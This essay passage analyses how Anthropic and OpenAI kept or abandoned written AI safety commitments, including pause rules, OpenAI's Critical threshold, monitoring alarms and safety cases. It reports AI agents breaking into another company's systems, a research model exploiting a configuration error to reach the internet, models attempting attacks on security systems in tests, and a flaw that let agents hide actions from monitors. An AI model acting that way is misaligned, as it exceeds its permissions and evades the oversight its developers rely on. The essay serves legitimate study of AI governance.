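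Both sides have a point, but the critics are closer to the truth about why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic had learned something important since 2023, that its tests gave ambiguous results. But that is a reason to write a rule for ambiguous cases, and Anthropic already followed one in practice when it introduced the level 3 safeguards without proof that they were needed. The other reasons were not new, and the main change was that the requirement was now close to taking effect. Karnofsky says that when he first promoted such policies, he already doubted that companies could protect model weights from states if powerful AI arrived soon. He also says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

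It is therefore fair to say that Anthropic removed a stopping rule because obeying it had become too great a sacrifice. This may still have been the right decision. If pausing alone would do almost no good, Anthropic should never have promised to do it, and keeping the promise just to be consistent would have been the kind of mistake escalation researchers warn about.

Anthropic also made the change openly, before any model had made it necessary. It could have kept the old policy and used an escape clause later. When METR introduced policies of this kind in 2023, it suggested that a company might continue in some scenarios if its rivals posed unacceptable risks, but only if it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky doubts that such an announcement would alarm anyone today. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk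 model, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to raise awareness of the danger. Executives would find that easier to write than an admission that their work is unsafe.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three revisions before version 3.0 and four more by July 2026.

Anthropic now relies more on its judgement at the time it makes a decision. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic may be right, but outsiders can no longer compare such a judgement with an earlier promise to pause.

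### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the higher threshold, called Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

That condition is much firmer than a promise to reconsider, because it sets a default. But a test score alone does not determine whether a model is Critical. A group of OpenAI's leaders weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's top management can reject. OpenAI can also end the halt by specifying new standards, so it could in principle satisfy this clause by writing another document. Elsewhere, however, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

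In 2026 OpenAI made five decisions relevant to how it uses such conditions. Several concerned reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

| Date | Decision | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pause work on the Astra model that did not meet new security controls | Tests of Astra's hacking ability |
| Announced 18 August | Pause reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release for two weeks, and hold back the largest planned run | A security incident in July and the tests of Astra |
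| Late September | Pause training of the most capable models for 11 days | A second security incident |
| Reported in late September | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests |
| 28 September | Call for safety documents before frontier training continues | Experience from the summer's incidents and pauses |

Only the decision of 7 August clearly followed a condition written beforehand. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused some work on Astra but allowed activities that met the new controls to continue. Development did not stop completely, though OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical.

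On 1 September, four days after restarting its largest reinforcement learning run, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI therefore never publicly described a model as Critical with inadequate safeguards, which is the situation a halt is meant for.

Acting on a suspicion gave OpenAI more time to prepare, and it had some evidence that the preparation had worked. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, an earlier model without its production safeguards attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But nobody has yet seen whether OpenAI would obey the halt if its safeguards were not ready and a competitor was about to overtake it.

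The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, show that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not cite this clause to explain its August decisions, so the episode gives no evidence about how well those restrictions would work.

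OpenAI was slower to review the framework. In April 2025 it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might have reached that level, the company said it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios.

### The pauses after incidents

In the July incident, AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI responded immediately by restricting how its research teams could run frontier models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. *Path to Astra* places the two-week pause after the incident. However, Fortune (2026) quotes the company telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to that incident specifically.

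It is hard to say how much each reason contributed. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never paused any part of its AI development because of safety concerns. The incident probably contributed to the pause, since models had already approached other thresholds in the framework without a reported pause.

The framework's thresholds describe model capabilities, so they did not cover the July incident, which concerned what models had done. OpenAI apparently had no published rule for how much training to stop after such an event. It still responded, which is better than Weick and Sutcliffe's warning about contingency plans would suggest, but only after the problem had harmed someone else.

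Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety work. That condition has no measure or threshold, so it allowed him to pause in August and would equally have allowed him to carry on.

OpenAI then wrote a more precise rule. When its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, its teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, which is a sensible default when doubt remains. The company also committed substantial resources to the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

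In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). The alarm rule called for pausing the activity that set off the alarm, so the broader pause was apparently a new decision.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found several ways out, which the company closed. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That isn't a very demanding standard, and there is no sign that the company had announced it beforehand.

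Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year that had found other weaknesses. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had decided in advance which test result would stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave it as an example of a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI could have judged the model against a general standard without setting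 a specific condition beforehand. Either way, it gave up a planned product because of evidence from its own tests, before any public failure of that product. This is the best sign in OpenAI's record that bad news can change a decision without an incident.

### Requiring a safety case before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants these documents to eventually become full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear power station.

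*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article by Bu Shuqing on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. Somebody outside the training team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Several senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alarm in time. If people discover a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a prepared procedure for pausing all affected runs.

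The guidelines include much of what the research on escalation recommends. The dissenting report gives reviewers a second account of the evidence. The automatic stop resembles the stop-loss orders that made traders sell losing assets, and the veto prevents a run from continuing by default when reviewers disagree. Under the guidelines, an approved safety case must also hold up against new evidence, whereas BAE Systems handed over the Nimrod's safety case as complete while many hazards were still open.

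The veto's main weakness is that everyone who holds it is a senior employee of the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI's guidelines make the leader of a training run accountable for its safety case, and this counts in her performance review. That may help, but it could also discourage her from reporting a problem late in the run. OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines internally and expected to keep changing them, so there is no record yet of a leader using the veto.

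A law could prevent a company from dropping such a requirement whenever it became inconvenient. Earlier in September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety regulation based on what AI systems can do. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a rule that also binds its rivals, but the proposal could still be a good one, since competition was part of the reason Anthropic gave up its own pause commitment.

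### Research plans

Safety researchers have also abandoned or cut back their own plans, and they seem to have relied less on written conditions than the companies did.

OpenAI announced its Superalignment programme in July 2023. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and promised the programme a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. In May 2024 the programme's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

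The programme as announced therefore lasted about ten months. No research result had shown that its approach could not work, and there is no sign that a written criterion led to its end. Although other people at OpenAI continued to work on alignment, the four-year plan lost its leaders and its team in the first year, so it is hardly an example of people keeping to a plan for too long.

MIRI, the research institute where Nate Soares works, took longer to change course. It began a new set of research directions in 2017 and kept most of the details private. At the end of 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed, meaning that Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. The people who had chosen the work also judged when its progress had been too slow for too long. Three years may be quick for difficult theoretical research,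 but outsiders can't really tell because they saw so little of it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, which try to break down the activity inside an AI model into parts that people can understand, and it released a large public collection of them in the summer of 2024. In March 2025, about eight months later, the team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests that differed from the training examples. It then gave less priority to research on them.

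The team does not appear to have promised beforehand to change direction if the simpler method won. But it had compared its approach with that method on a useful task, which made the disappointing result hard to dismiss. It also reduced its investment without having to declare the whole approach worthless.

*Have we already lost?* describes a plan from 2024 whose owners were much harder to identify. According to this account, the safety community largely carried it out. The community invested heavily in Anthropic, in tests of dangerous capabilities and in alignment methods for current systems. It also explored research that was not yet feasible, hoping AI could help with it later. It put the least effort into working out how to turn AI's help into actual solutions, which some people hoped to improvise.

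Nobody had set in writing a date or a result for reassessing the plan. The bad news arrived over about two years and included the weakened commitments and some ambitious research that did not pay off. But the author thinks improvised alignment work is going a fair bit better than expected, and doesn't believe the community has lost. Separate conditions for different parts of the plan would have suited this mixed result better than a single condition for abandoning all of it.

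### What a handful of cases can show

On three well-documented occasions, a developer strengthened its safeguards when its model approached a capability threshold in the company's framework. Anthropic did so in May 2025, and OpenAI did so in June 2025 for biology and in August 2026 for cybersecurity. Three cases are too few to reliably tell a fairly dependable system from one that works half the time. If companies acted on 80% of such conditions, they would act on all three about half the time, and if they acted on only 50%, they would still do so one time in eight.

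The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the cases are not a random sample. A company has an incentive to announce that it followed its framework, while one that explains away signs that a model has crossed a threshold may leave no public trace. Karnofsky's description of the pressure inside Anthropic shows why such cases are plausible. The research plans have a similar bias, since people can more easily write about a plan they dropped than about one they should have dropped but still believe in, which for now will look like a plan that is going well.

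Most of the companies' decisions were burdensome, but Anthropic removed the most burdensome requirement before it applied. One example is not enough to establish that developers keep their conditions only while the burden is tolerable, particularly when Karnofsky had a serious argument that the requirement was a bad one. A better test would be a company that still believed in its condition, had no safeguards ready and was about to lose its lead.
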